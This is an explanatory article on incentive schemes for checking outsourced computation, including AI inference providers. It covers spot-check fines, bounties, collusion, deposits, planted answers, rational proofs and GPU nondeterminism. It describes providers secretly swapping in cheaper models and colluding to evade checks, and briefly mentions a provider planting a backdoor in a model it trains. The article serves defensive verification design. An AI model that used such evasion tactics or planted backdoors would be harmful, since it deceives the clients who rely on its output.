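# Incentive Schemes for Checking Untrusted Compute Providers: Penalties, Rewards, and the Assumptions of Rationality and Non-Collusion

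## What are incentive schemes for outsourced computation, and what do they assume?

An incentive scheme for outsourced computation is a set of rewards, checks and fines under which a party hired to run a computation earns most by running it correctly. The client pays for the computation, the provider runs it, and a verifier, who may be the client or someone the client pays, checks the provider's work. The idea predates the current market for AI services. In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation*, Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues (2008) had in mind projects such as SETI@home, which sent radio-telescope data to volunteers' home computers for analysis and sometimes received made-up results.

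Language models sold as a service raise the same problem. Suppose a client pays ten dollars for a batch of answers from a large model, which costs the provider six dollars to run. A much smaller model would cost one dollar. If the provider secretly runs the small model, its profit rises from four dollars to nine, and the client still receives fluent text. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list this substitution as hard to detect from outside, along with a subtler deviation in which the provider stores the model's numbers at lower precision than advertised. Companies other than the model's developer could also cheat. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions that routing services, which pass a user's request on to a model, could substitute a cheaper one, and warns that judging from the output alone is unreliable.

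The obvious check is to run the large model on the same prompts and compare the outputs. This would cost a client with the right hardware another six dollars, bringing the total to sixteen for a result it could have produced itself for six. Most clients don't have that hardware, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls rerunning large models locally infeasible. Some jobs have answers that are hard to find but easy to check, as with a completed sudoku. For many others, as Belenkiy and colleagues point out, checking an answer takes as much work as computing it again. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) includes in its definition of the problem that a check is only useful if it takes much less effort than the computation.

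Incentive schemes avoid this problem by checking rarely and punishing heavily. Suppose the client recomputes one batch in ten, chosen at random, at an average cost of sixty cents a batch. A provider caught giving wrong answers loses its ten-dollar payment and is fined fifty dollars. Switching to the small model then earns the provider an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 3 dollars a batch, compared with four for honest work, so a provider that cares only about money will run the large model. The client has no proof that any of the nine unchecked batches is right, but trusts them because the provider would expect to earn less by faking them. This is weaker assurance than proof, but it costs much less.

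### The alternatives

The oldest alternative is replication, in which the client gives the same job to several providers and accepts the majority answer. This multiplies the cost and works only if most of the providers are honest. It also requires providers to fail independently, which Woodcock and colleagues consider unrealistic for cloud services, where providers often use similar hardware and software. Refereed delegation needs only one honest provider. When two providers disagree, a referee finds the first step where their computations differ and reruns only that step. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to machine learning. Its referee reruns a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, using about a hundredth of the resources that the whole model needs. The client still pays for the job at least twice, and gets a wrong answer if every provider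 is dishonest.

With cryptographic proofs, the provider first publishes a fingerprint of its model and then attaches to each answer a short mathematical proof that this model produced it. This requires no assumptions about the provider's motives, but making the proof takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues explain that the proof must account for every intermediate value in the computation, and that it uses a kind of whole-number arithmetic that the fast matrix units of AI chips were not designed for. In 2025 Arun and colleagues put the overhead at ten thousand times the original computation or more.

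That figure is now out of date. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype, and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 chip produces proofs for about 110 tokens (word fragments) a second, and that checking the proof for a request of about a thousand tokens takes some 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. The overhead was about 72 times the normal GPU cost, or 94 times at the heaviest load. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours per thousand tokens.

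Proofs for large models are now possible, but they are far too expensive to attach to every reply. Proving the six-dollar batch would cost more than four hundred dollars, while the random check cost sixty cents. A client could instead demand a proof for one reply in a hundred, chosen after the replies have arrived, which would bring the average overhead below the price of one extra run. But a provider that failed to produce the proof would have to lose something, so the client would again need to set fines.

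Secure hardware adds much less overhead. A trusted execution environment is a part of a machine whose contents the operator cannot read or alter. The chip signs an attestation, which is a certificate of the code running inside. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on H100 chips. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% with a careful configuration and 30–40% with stock settings.

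A client who relies on protected hardware must trust the chip maker and whoever set up the machine. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a breach at Phala, a company that sells only inference protected this way, in which the breached server had been running in a developer bypass mode. Physical access is another weakness. SecurityWeek reported an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers placed a device between the processor and memory and extracted the keys that sign attestations. This is a problem for outsourced computation because the party under suspicion often owns the machine.

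### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

Incentive schemes don't need proofs or special chips, but they rely on game theory to predict what providers will do. A player's payoff is what it ends up with, which here means payments minus costs. Its best response is the action with the highest payoff, given what the other players do.

Suppose two providers, A and B, receive the same batch. If their answers agree, the client pays each of them ten dollars. If the answers differ, the client recomputes the batch, pays only for the right answer and fines the provider that gave the wrong answer ten dollars. Suppose also that the small model's answers are always wrong, and that two cheating providers would use the same small model and so agree. Each cell shows A's payoff and then B's, in dollars.

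| | B runs the large model | B runs the small model |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the large model | 4, 4 | 4, −11 |
| A runs the small model | −11, 4 | 9, 9 |

If B works honestly, A does better by working, which earns it 4, than by cheating, which earns it −11. If B cheats, A does better by cheating, which earns it 9, than by working, which earns it 4. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. This game has two, one in which both providers work and one in which both cheat, and both providers earn more when they cheat together.

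Belenkiy and colleagues and *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido, 2022) give the same pattern in general form. Let R be the reward, C the cost of honest work, F the fine, Δ the saving from a shortcut and q the chance that the shortcut gives the right answer. Honest work pays R − C whatever the other provider does. Cheating pays R − (C − Δ) if the other provider cheats in the same way, and qR − (1 − q)F − (C − Δ) if the other is honest. The table uses R = 10, C = 6, F = 10, Δ = 5 and q = 0. In practice q is often well above zero. For example, a small model gets many easy questions right, and a volunteer who answers "no alien signal" without looking at the data is almost never wrong.

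Both papers remove the bad equilibrium with a bounty, an extra payment to a provider whose right answer exposes a wrong one. With a $6 bounty, a provider who works honestly while the other cheats earns $10 instead of $4, more than the $9 from joining in the cheating. Honest work is then a dominant strategy, a provider's best choice whatever the other does. Designers prefer this to a Nash equilibrium because the provider no longer has to guess how the other will behave.

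### Honest, rational and malicious providers

All of this reasoning assumes a rational provider, which picks the action with the highest expected payoff, counting only the payments and costs in the model. An honest provider, which Belenkiy and colleagues call diligent, follows the client's instructions even when cheating would earn it more. A malicious provider may do anything, including things that lose it money.

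A client cannot tell from a single wrong answer whether a cheating provider is rational or malicious, but the two respond differently to a fine. A rational provider that swaps models to save five dollars stops once the expected fine exceeds the saving. A malicious provider may want the wrong answer for its own sake. Arun and colleagues give the example of a provider that is hired to train a model and plants a backdoor in it, a hidden fault that the attacker can trigger later. Such a provider treats the fine as the price of the attack. The fine still limits the damage somewhat, because a provider that can no longer cover the next fine gets no more jobs.

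Designs that tolerate malicious parties usually require many honest ones, typically at least two-thirds of the participants according to Belenkiy and colleagues. An incentive scheme can in principle work with no honest participants, provided that every participant is rational. Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido extend this assumption of rationality to the client, who may also cheat if doing so is profitable. For instance, a client could send different inputs to the provider and the verifier, then refuse to pay because the two honest answers differ. Their protocol requires the client to sign every input, so the provider can show what it received.

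### What most schemes take for granted

Most schemes need the following conditions in addition to rationality. A proof that honesty is the most profitable strategy applies only where these conditions hold.

- The client can collect the fine. A provider in another country, or one that can reappear under a new name, may simply walk away. Belenkiy and colleagues therefore let the client hire only providers with enough credit to cover the fine, and Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido take a deposit at the start. Large fines have a cost of their own, since they shut out honest providers who cannot tie up that much money.
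- Somebody can establish which answer is right. In the simplest schemes the client recomputes the disputed job. Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido use a trusted payment service that never recomputes anything; a provider accused of cheating appeals to two more verifiers chosen at random, and either side can keep appealing. This protects the innocent party as long as more than half of the available verifiers are not colluding.
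- Providers are risk-neutral, which is to say that they compare averages and ignore the spread. In the random-check example, cheating means a 90% chance of gaining nine dollars and a 10% chance of losing fifty-one. A gambler might take that bet even though its average is worse than the four dollars from honest work. A cautious provider is easier to deter, but the fear of a mistaken fine may also keep it out of the market.
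- Nothing outside the contract rewards a wrong answer. The calculation counts five dollars saved on computing. If a competitor of the client offers the provider a hundred dollars to corrupt a batch, an expected fine of five dollars will not stop it.
- Providers do not collude. A Nash equilibrium rules out gains by one player acting alone, and a dominant strategy does no more than that. In the game with the bounty, two providers who can trust each other still make eighteen dollars between them by both cheating, against eight by both working.
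- The computation is repeatable, so that an honest verifier who runs the same job gets the same answer. A language model usually picks its words partly at random. Belenkiy and colleagues' remedy for randomized jobs is to have the client supply the seed, the starting number from which the program derives its random choices.

### Why honest machines can disagree

A language model can produce different outputs on different machines even with the same seed, because the arithmetic can come out differently. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each sum rounds down to 1000, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. A language model computes sums of thousands of terms, and a GPU splits each sum into parts that it computes in parallel.

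How it splits them depends on the chip. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain that the standard software picks a different multiplication routine for each type of GPU, with a different order of addition. They add that the matrix units of successive Nvidia generations round in different and undocumented ways. Even on one chip, the order can change with the number of requests the server handles together, so a reply may depend on how busy the provider was.

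The discrepancies are tiny, but they matter when two candidates for the next token are almost tied. A rounding error can then decide between them, and the two texts diverge from that token on. Cooper and colleagues cite earlier tests of the same models on twelve combinations of hardware and settings, with random word choice switched off. In those tests, the outputs of reasoning models, which write out their working at length, diverged on almost every problem within about the first hundred tokens.

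An incentive scheme can therefore fine honest providers. A provider that runs a computation correctly on H100 chips may still fail the check if the verifier reruns it on older A100s. *Hawkeye* (Badash et al., 2026) concludes that simply comparing an auditor's rerun with the original output is not sufficient, since even a correct computation may not match bit for bit.

One remedy is to make all machines produce identical results. *EigenAI* (2026) takes the simplest approach and requires a single GPU architecture, which narrows the choice of providers and verifiers. Arun and colleagues instead wrote a software library that fixes the order of every addition on any GPU, with an overhead of around 60% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Cooper and colleagues do something similar for the linear layers, the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation. In all seven of their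 test cases, an A100, an L40S and an H100 gave identical bits. With the usual routines, no case matched on all three chips, even at higher precision. The model's remaining operations still run on ordinary code, whose results could in principle differ from chip to chip.

The other remedy is to accept answers that are close enough. This avoids penalizing an honest provider for using a different chip, but it also lets through any shortcut whose errors are within the tolerance, which may well include slightly lowering the model's precision.

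## How large must the fine be when the client spot-checks one provider?

We assume for now that an audit always tells a right answer from a wrong one, so honest providers are never fined for rounding errors. The client still catches only a small share of the wrong answers, so the fines on those must exceed the profit from the ones it misses.

### The basic condition

With a single provider, R, C, F, Δ and q mean the same as in the two-provider game. Belenkiy and colleagues add the probability a that the client audits a given job, and the provider cannot tell in advance which jobs those will be. It loses the payment and owes the fine only if an audit shows that its answer is wrong. The client catches a shortcut only if the answer is wrong and that job happens to come up for audit, which has probability

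p = a(1 − q).

On average the shortcut therefore earns

R(1 − p) − Fp − (C − Δ).

A client that knows the provider's costs can compare this with R − C directly. Honest work pays at least as well as cheating when p(R + F) ≥ Δ. A provider that gets caught loses the payment R and pays the fine F, so the sum of the two, multiplied by the chance p of getting caught, must be at least as large as the saving Δ.

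Most clients don't know Δ. It depends on the provider's hardware and even, as Belenkiy and colleagues note, on how busy the provider is at the moment. Their way around this is to make the shortcut worthless before costs come into it. The payments alone average R(1 − p) − Fp, and this is zero or less exactly when

F/R ≥ (1 − p)/p.

The cost of running a shortcut can't be negative, so under this condition a cheating provider breaks even at best. An honest provider earns R − C, which is positive as long as the price exceeds the cost of the work. A rational provider will therefore either work honestly or turn the job down. The condition does not depend on C or Δ.

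Suppose a job has R = 1 and C = 0.8, and the client audits one in a hundred such jobs. The provider's shortcut is to return nonsense, which costs nothing and is never right, so q = 0 and p = 0.01. If the client knows the costs, it needs 0.01 × (1 + F) ≥ 0.8, so the fine must be at least 79. The cost-free condition requires a fine of at least 99, about a quarter more. The gap is wider when the shortcut saves less. If an equally useless shortcut saved only 0.1, a fine of 9 would be enough, but the cost-free condition would still require 99.

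### Answers that are easy to guess

The larger problem is q. A volunteer who always reports "no alien signal" might be right 99% of the time, which makes q 0.99. Then p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, because 99 in 100 audits find a correct answer, and the cost-free fine rises to 9,999 times the reward. The client can't simply accept 99% accuracy, because it is paying people to find the rare signal.

The theorem of Belenkiy and colleagues allows for this by letting the client choose a target accuracy. If the target is 90%, the client calculates p as though q were 0.9, and any rational provider that takes the job will use the cheapest program that is right at least 90% of the time. In the example, the fine is 999 for 90% accuracy and 9,999 for 99%, and it grows without limit as the target approaches 100%.

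To fix this, Belenkiy and colleagues require the provider to record the input and output of every elementary step of the prescribed program, which they call the inner state. Along with the answer, the provider sends the client a hash of this record, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the record changes. When the client audits the job, it reruns the program and compares hashes. This catches a volunteer who guessed "no" without running the program, even though the answer is right.

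This works only if there is no shortcut to the inner state either. Belenkiy and colleagues call this the unique inner state assumption: a method that takes a fraction γ of the work of the honest computation produces the correct inner state with probability at most γ, apart from a negligible chance of a lucky guess. A cheating provider can then do no better than run some jobs properly and make up the rest. Each made-up job saves C and loses a(R + F) on average, so cheating is never profitable when a(R + F) ≥ C. Belenkiy and colleagues again give a condition that leaves out C, F/R ≥ 1/a, which is sufficient because the price R exceeds C. For the alien-signal job, the fine falls from 9,999 to 100.

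The assumption is about jobs drawn at random from some pool. If the same jobs keep coming back, a provider can store the old hashes and resend them with almost no computation. Checking a hash of the inner state also rules out honest improvements to the program. Belenkiy and colleagues mention a SETI@home user who wrote an "optimized" program whose outputs the official software could not reproduce, and another modified program that skipped the computation and sent bogus results. An inner-state check would reject both, even if the optimized program's conclusions were right.

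Hashing the steps of a job also adds work. Pham, Khouzani and Cid (2014) point out in *Optimal Contracts for Outsourced Computation* that if the job is itself to hash a long string, hashing the steps takes at least as much work as the job. With language models, a more basic problem is that a single intermediate value that rounds differently on another chip changes the whole hash, so an inner-state check on a neural network needs software that gives identical bits on every machine.

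### Planted answers

*Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) introduced an older check for search jobs that takes much less computation. Suppose a client wants to find a secret number and knows only its scrambled form. Scrambling is easy to do and practically impossible to undo, so the only method is to scramble every candidate and compare the results with the known form. The client divides the candidates among many providers. Nearly every share lacks the secret number, so a provider that reports "not found" without searching will almost always be right.

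Golle and Mironov have the client pick a few numbers from each provider's share, scramble them, and add the results, which they call ringers, to the list of targets. The provider must report every match and does not know which targets are real.

Suppose there are n ringers and the client pays only if the provider returns all of them. A provider that searches a fraction x of its share finds them all with probability xⁿ, so it expects to earn xⁿR − xC. Since xⁿ is never more than x, this is at most x(R − C), while searching the whole share earns R − C. Honest work therefore pays best even without a fine. To check every job, the client only has to scramble n numbers, while the search itself may require scrambling billions. The client must hide the number of ringers, or a provider could stop as soon as it had found them all. It can do this by adding decoy targets that match nothing in the share.

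In *Distributed Computing with Payout*, Golle and Stubblebine later built a scheme for paid participants, explicitly assuming that these participants act for financial gain. Belenkiy and colleagues start from the same assumption.

Planting a question takes little compute only when the client can start from an answer and construct the question. A client that buys text from a language model can't do this, because it must run the model to know the right output for a planted prompt. Planting then takes as much compute as an audit.

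### When fines, audits and budgets have limits

In theory, a large enough fine makes any audit rate sufficient, but Pham and colleagues argue that a huge fine is not a credible threat because the client could never collect it. They therefore cap the fine, perhaps at the size of the provider's deposit, and also cap the reward and the share of jobs the client can audit. A client that sends out a thousand jobs a day and has the machines to rerun fifty can audit at most 5%. It also has to choose those fifty at random. If it reran whichever job came in when a machine fell idle, a provider could learn the pattern and work honestly only on those jobs.

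The client wants the cheapest contract that gets honest work. With inner-state hashing, and ignoring any profit margin, the provider accepts the contract if R ≥ C and works honestly if a(R + F) ≥ C. If each audit costs the client g, the client pays an average of R + ga per job.

The fine should always be as large as the cap allows. An honest provider never pays it in this model, so raising it costs nobody anything. The client can then choose between auditing more often and paying a higher reward. A higher reward deters cheating because a provider who is caught loses more, but the client pays it on every job. If the client audits just often enough to deter cheating, a = C/(R + F), its cost per job is R + gC/(R + F). Raising the reward lowers this cost only while R + F is below √(gC). So the client should pay no more than C if C + F is already at least √(gC), and otherwise raise the reward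 until R + F equals √(gC).

The table applies this rule to a job that costs the provider 1, for a client with unsuitable hardware whose audits cost 9 each.

| Largest collectible fine | Reward | Share of jobs audited | Client's average cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 33% | 6.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 4.00 |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 1.90 |
| 99 | 1 | 1% | 1.09 |

Even with no fine, outsourcing costs this client less than the 9 it would spend doing the job itself. The provider's only punishment is then losing its payment, which is three times its costs.

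If the client can pay no more than 2.5 and collect no fine, it must audit 40% of jobs, and its cost rises to 6.10. If it can audit only 20%, the reward and fine must total at least 5. A client that can audit at most 20%, pay at most 2.5 and collect a fine of at most 2 cannot induce a rational provider to work honestly, because 0.2 × (2.5 + 2) = 0.9, which is less than 1.

Pham and colleagues also consider whether the client should do some of the jobs itself. They conclude that, when an audit means redoing the job, the client should outsource either every job or, if it has the capacity and the contract would cost more than g per job, none.

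The client can save further by paying more for jobs that pass an audit than for unaudited jobs. Suppose the largest reward is 3 and the largest fine is 1. The client audits a quarter of the jobs and pays 3 for each one that passes, but only 1/3 for each unaudited job. The provider still averages 1 per job, and the client's cost drops from 5 to 3.25.

This scheme has two problems. First, a cautious provider may refuse it, because even honest pay is a gamble. Under a flat reward, only cheating is a gamble, so a contract designed for a risk-neutral provider also works for a cautious one. Second, the client has a reason to audit less than it promised, because it pays so little for unaudited jobs, and no provider can tell from one job whether the true rate is 30% or 60%. Pham and colleagues designed a protocol to prevent such under-auditing. Two providers each send the client a random number in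 sealed form, and the two numbers together determine what the client must do with the job. Once the job is over, either provider can check that the client did it, and can go to court if it did not.

### When a second provider is cheaper than more audits

The client can sometimes send the same job to two providers and compare the results instead of auditing. In the contract that Pham and colleagues study, both providers pay the fine if the results differ. Neither provider knows whether the other has the same job, and with inner-state hashing, two independent guesses practically never match.

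Duplicating a job costs an extra C and checks two providers at once. A client that relies on duplication alone needs to duplicate a share C/(C + 2F) of its jobs, while one that relies on audits alone needs to audit a share C/(C + F). With C = 1 and a fine of F = 9, that means duplicating 5.3% of jobs or auditing 10%. The client with expensive audits would cut its average cost from 1.90 to 1.05 by switching to duplication.

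Duplication is always cheaper than auditing when an audit costs at least as much as the job, as it usually does for a client that audits by recomputing. When an audit costs less than half as much as the job, the client should audit first and duplicate only after it has used up its audit capacity. Between these two thresholds, the cheaper option depends on the largest possible fine. Taking the cost of the job as 1, suppose an audit costs 0.6. If the largest fine is 1, auditing is cheaper, with an average cost of 1.30 against 1.33 for duplication. If the largest fine is 9, duplication is cheaper, at 1.05 against 1.06. The client never gains by hiring a third provider.

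These savings depend on neither provider knowing whether the other has the same job. *Incentive Engineering for Outsourced Computation in the Face of Collusion* (Khouzani, Pham and Cid, 2014) shows that if each can find out, occasional duplication does nothing to discourage cheating on the jobs that only one provider receives. The client whose audits cost 9 would then have to duplicate every job, at a cost of 2, unless it could collect a fine of at least 8, in which case audits alone would cost no more.

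If the providers can also agree on a shared wrong answer, comparing their results won't expose it. The client could audit matching answers too, but then it would be paying a second provider for no extra security. Khouzani and colleagues show that the best contract of this kind never uses a second provider. In their analysis, duplication becomes worthwhile again only with bounties.

### Providers who cannot pay

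Economists call a party judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the harm it may have to pay for. *The judgment proof problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that such parties take too little care because they cannot lose more than they own. In the example with R = 1 and C = 0.8, a provider with assets of 30 loses the same amount whether the fine is 30 or 99. If the client audits one job in a hundred, cheating earns this provider an average of 0.99 − 0.30 = 0.69 a job, against 0.20 for honest work. To deter it, the client has to audit about one job in 39.

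A provider with few assets has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, $70,000 of a $100,000 policy covers damages that the insured party could never have paid anyway, so seven-tenths of the premium brings it no benefit. Insurance also weakens the incentive to take care if the insurer cannot observe how careful the customer is, and a client would face the same problem with a provider insured against fines. Shavell (2005) examines requiring parties to prove that they hold enough assets or insurance before they may act. Belenkiy and colleagues' rule that the client hires only providers with enough credit to cover the fine is a private version of this requirement.

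A court may refuse to enforce a fine even if the provider can afford it. In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) compares how courts in four countries limit penalties in contracts for expert services. English courts strike down a penalty that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest, and have accepted a default interest rate four times the standard one. US courts keep penalties close to the actual loss. German courts may not reduce a penalty that merchants have negotiated individually, but they are strict about standard terms. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, concludes that the law limits the fine more tightly on small jobs, while the provider's capital is the tighter limit on large ones.

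Spot-checks on cheap jobs work poorly under such rules because they rely on fines many times larger than the price. If a wrong answer cost the client about the price of the job and a court allowed a fine equal to that loss, the client in the example would have to audit 40% of its jobs. With a fine of three times the loss, Bauer's central figure for England, it would still have to audit 20%.

With a deposit, the client at least doesn't have to pursue the provider for the fine. On a blockchain, a program can hold the deposit and seize it automatically after a failed audit. Qazi (2026) notes in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* that the provider then has no reason to doubt that it will be punished. Recent designs for AI work rely on such deposits, including *TAO* (2025) for neural network outputs and *OVIG* (2026) for training.

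A provider can't earn a return elsewhere on money locked in a deposit, so the client pays a higher price to make up for it. In Qazi's model, the reward has to cover the provider's work, what its hardware could earn in another use, any mistaken fines, and the forgone return on the deposit. The deposit is inversely proportional to the audit rate, so a client that halves its audits doubles the deposit.

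The cost of a deposit depends on how long the money stays locked. Suppose capital costs 10% a year and the provider deposits 79 for a single job with a price of 1. Locking the deposit for a day costs about 0.02. Locking it for thirty days, to leave time for audits and appeals, costs 0.65, more than three times the provider's profit. At that point, it is cheaper to audit more often and require a smaller deposit. If an audit costs 0.8, the combined cost of audits and locked capital is lowest, at roughly 0.14 a job, when the client audits about 9% of jobs and requires a deposit of about 8. Using one deposit to back many jobs would also save capital, but a provider could then cheat on several jobs and lose the deposit only once.

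Qazi also identifies a case in which no deposit is large enough. A deposit deters cheating only to the extent that cheating fails audits more often than honest work does. If a cheaper model's output passes as often as the real model's, the provider risks nothing extra by cheating, whatever the size of its deposit. Qazi considers this danger greatest in networks that audit by sampling outputs, including those that sell AI inference.

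## Can a payment rule make the true answer pay best without a check of that answer?

Auditing an answer usually means redoing the job. In *Rational Proofs*, Azar and Micali (2012) designed payment rules that avoid this. The provider sends an answer, the client runs one random test that takes little compute, and a formula sets the payment based on the answer and the test result. The true answer earns more on average than any other. The client charges no fines and never learns whether the answer was right, so it relies on a rational provider to send the answer that pays best.

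### Paying for a forecast

The formula comes from the study of forecasting. Suppose a company pays a forecaster to estimate the probability of rain tomorrow. Paying a dollar times the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome would reward exaggeration. A forecaster who says 70% would earn 70 cents if it rains and 30 cents if it stays dry. If the true probability is 70%, saying so earns 58 cents on average, while saying 100% earns 70 cents on average.

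A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which the true probability pays best. Azar and Micali use the Brier rule, which is based on the squared distance between forecast and outcome. If r is the reported probability, their version pays

2 − 2(1 − r)² if it rains, and 2 − 2r² if it stays dry.

The payment always lies between 0 and 2. If the true probability is s, the average payment is

2 − 2s(1 − s) − 2(r − s)².

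The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when r = s and lowers the payment otherwise. If the true probability is 70%, reporting 70% earns 1.58 on average and reporting 100% earns 1.40.

### Counting with a single test

Azar and Micali apply this rule to a counting problem. A logical formula has n variables, each true or false, so there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. The client wants to know how many of them make the formula true. For large n, counting them can take far more computation than the client can do, but testing one assignment takes little longer than reading the formula.

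1. The provider reports a count y.
2. The client sets each variable by a coin flip and checks whether the resulting assignment makes the formula true.
3. The client treats y/2ⁿ as a forecast of the chance that this test succeeds, and pays by the Brier rule.

For example, the formula "A or B" is true for three of the four assignments. A provider that reports three earns 1.625 on average, while one that reports two or four earns 1.5.

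A client that sees the formula come out true cannot tell from this test whether the count is two, three or four. The incentive works because the provider must report a count before it knows which assignment the client will pick. At that point its payment still depends on chance, and reporting the true count gives it the highest average payment.

### How much a wrong answer costs

For a formula with n variables, a wrong count lowers the provider's average payment by 2(error/2ⁿ)² payment units. An error of one costs 0.125 units for "A or B", but only about 2 × 10⁻¹² units for a formula with 20 variables, which has 1,048,576 assignments. The client would have to set the payment unit at about $550 billion to make that smaller loss equal one dollar.

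Larger errors also reduce the payment very little. A provider could skip 99.9% of the work by testing only a thousand random assignments and reporting the proportion that succeed. If the true proportion is one half, the implied count will typically be off by more than 16,000, yet the provider's average payment falls only from 1.5 to 1.4995, or about 0.03%.

The utility gap is the smallest expected loss that a provider suffers for giving a wrong answer, with the client's budget held fixed so that the gap can't be widened just by raising all the payments. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2018), in *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees*, object that an honest provider may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one, a difference that real companies may ignore.

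Some problems allow a much larger gap. Suppose the client asks whether a sudoku has a solution. It pays 1/2 for "no", 1 for "yes" with a valid solution, and nothing for "yes" with an invalid one. Whether or not a solution exists, the provider earns 1/2 less by lying. The client does check a "yes", but it can't check a "no".

Chen and colleagues extend this to problems that a client could solve by asking several such questions, all fixed in advance. If k questions are enough, a one-round protocol can make a wrong final answer cost the provider a share of the budget proportional to 1/k. When k is constant, that share stays the same however large the input is. The client needs very little memory and few random bits. The optimization problems they list as suited to this approach include finding the largest fully connected group in a network and variants of the travelling salesman problem.

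### Many bad answers instead of one good one

In Azar and Micali's original model, the provider has unlimited computing power and maximizes only its payment, without subtracting computing costs. A real company may save more on computing by taking a shortcut than it loses in payment by giving a wrong answer.

In 2014 Guo, Hubáček, Rosen and Vald replied with rational arguments, which assume a provider with limited computing power. They also require that a provider that always answers wrongly suffer a loss that doesn't shrink too fast as the input grows. Campanelli and Gennaro explain in *Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* (2017) that the client can then multiply all payments until this loss exceeds the full cost of honest work. If that work costs one dollar and a wrong answer loses the provider a thousandth of a payment unit, the unit must be worth more than $1,000.

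This works for a single job, but a provider with limited machines and plenty of jobs may earn more by guessing. *Sequentially Composable Rational Proofs* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2015) shows this with an example in which the provider reports how many of the n entries in a list are ones. The client reads one random entry and pays by the Brier rule. An honest provider reads all n entries and earns at most 2. A provider that reports a random number does almost no work and earns about 4/3 on average, whatever the list contains. Two random answers earn more on average than one honest count, and the provider could send far more than two in the same time. Multiplying the payments doesn't help, because it raises the guesser's income by the same factor.

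A provider that always reports that half the entries are ones earns a guaranteed payment of exactly 1.5 per job without doing the work, and honest work never earns more than 2. The client could remove this profit by charging an entry fee of 1.5, but an honest provider would then earn nothing on a list that really is half ones.

The problem arises because the Brier rule pays nearly as much for a rough answer as for an exact one. Campanelli and Gennaro want pay to match effort instead. They call a protocol sequentially composable if a provider cannot earn more in total, beyond a small tolerance, by using the computation needed for one honest answer to produce several answers that each need less.

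Their 2017 protocol, which applies to programs that run as a sequence of small steps, pays the full reward or nothing. The provider first sends the program's final state, meaning the full contents of its memory, and then the state halfway through. The client flips a coin to choose the first or second half, the provider sends the state at the midpoint of that half, and so on until only two neighbouring states remain. The client then checks whether one step of the program leads from the first to the second, and pays only if it does. For a program of about a million steps, this takes 20 rounds.

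Refereed delegation uses a similar search, but the referee uses the disagreement between two providers to find the faulty step. With only one provider, the client must search at random. If the final state is false, at least one step is invalid, and the client may have only one chance in a million of finding it.

Campanelli and Gennaro need two further assumptions to show that a lazy provider can't profit from these odds. One is that the provider decides what to compute before the search begins. Otherwise it can invent states until the last round and then compute a single valid step from an invented one. Demanding instant replies may not prevent this, because a network delay usually lasts longer than one step of computation. A better remedy is to make the provider send a hash of all the states in advance and later prove that each state it reveals is one of those hashed.

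The other assumption is that a provider that does t steps' worth of work can produce at most t valid steps, except with a small probability. It resembles the unique inner state assumption of Belenkiy and colleagues. This is a strong requirement, because if a program spends half its time filling memory with zeros, a provider can predict many of its steps without running it.

Under both assumptions, a provider that does half the work receives the payment at most about half the time. Two half-finished jobs may therefore earn as much as one finished job, but no more. A provider with more jobs than it can handle could then be indifferent between honest work and cheating.

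### Providers with a joint plan

A client with two providers can question them separately. Chen, McCauley and Singh (2015), in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers*, study providers that work as a team. The providers may agree beforehand on how each will respond to every possible question, but once the protocol starts, they can't communicate, and neither sees the client's messages to the other. They maximize their total payment, and may divide it in any way that they or the client fix in advance, as long as the division doesn't depend on what happens during the protocol.

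The true answer can still pay such a team best. Suppose a client wants to know whether the points of a network with 100 links can be colored with three colors so that no two linked points share a color. If the team answers "no", it earns 0.9975. If it answers "yes", the client picks a link at random and asks the first provider for the colors of both ends. The client then picks one of those ends at random and asks the second provider for its color. The team earns 1 if the first provider names two different colors and the second provider names the same color as the first for that point, and nothing otherwise.

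If a valid coloring exists, the providers can agree on it beforehand and earn 1. If none exists, any list of colors the second provider uses gives the same color to both ends of at least one link. When the client picks that link, the first provider has to name two different colors, so it contradicts the second provider about at least one end. The client therefore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of catching a false "yes", so the lie earns at most 0.995 on average, less than the 0.9975 for a truthful "no".

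In the earlier game with two providers and a small model, cheating together paid better because the client only compared their answers. Here, planning together beforehand and pooling their payments would not help the providers, but communicating during the protocol would. If the second provider learned which link the client had picked and what the first had answered, it could give a matching color every time. Chen and colleagues note that a protocol in which every provider sees every message is no stronger than one with a single provider.

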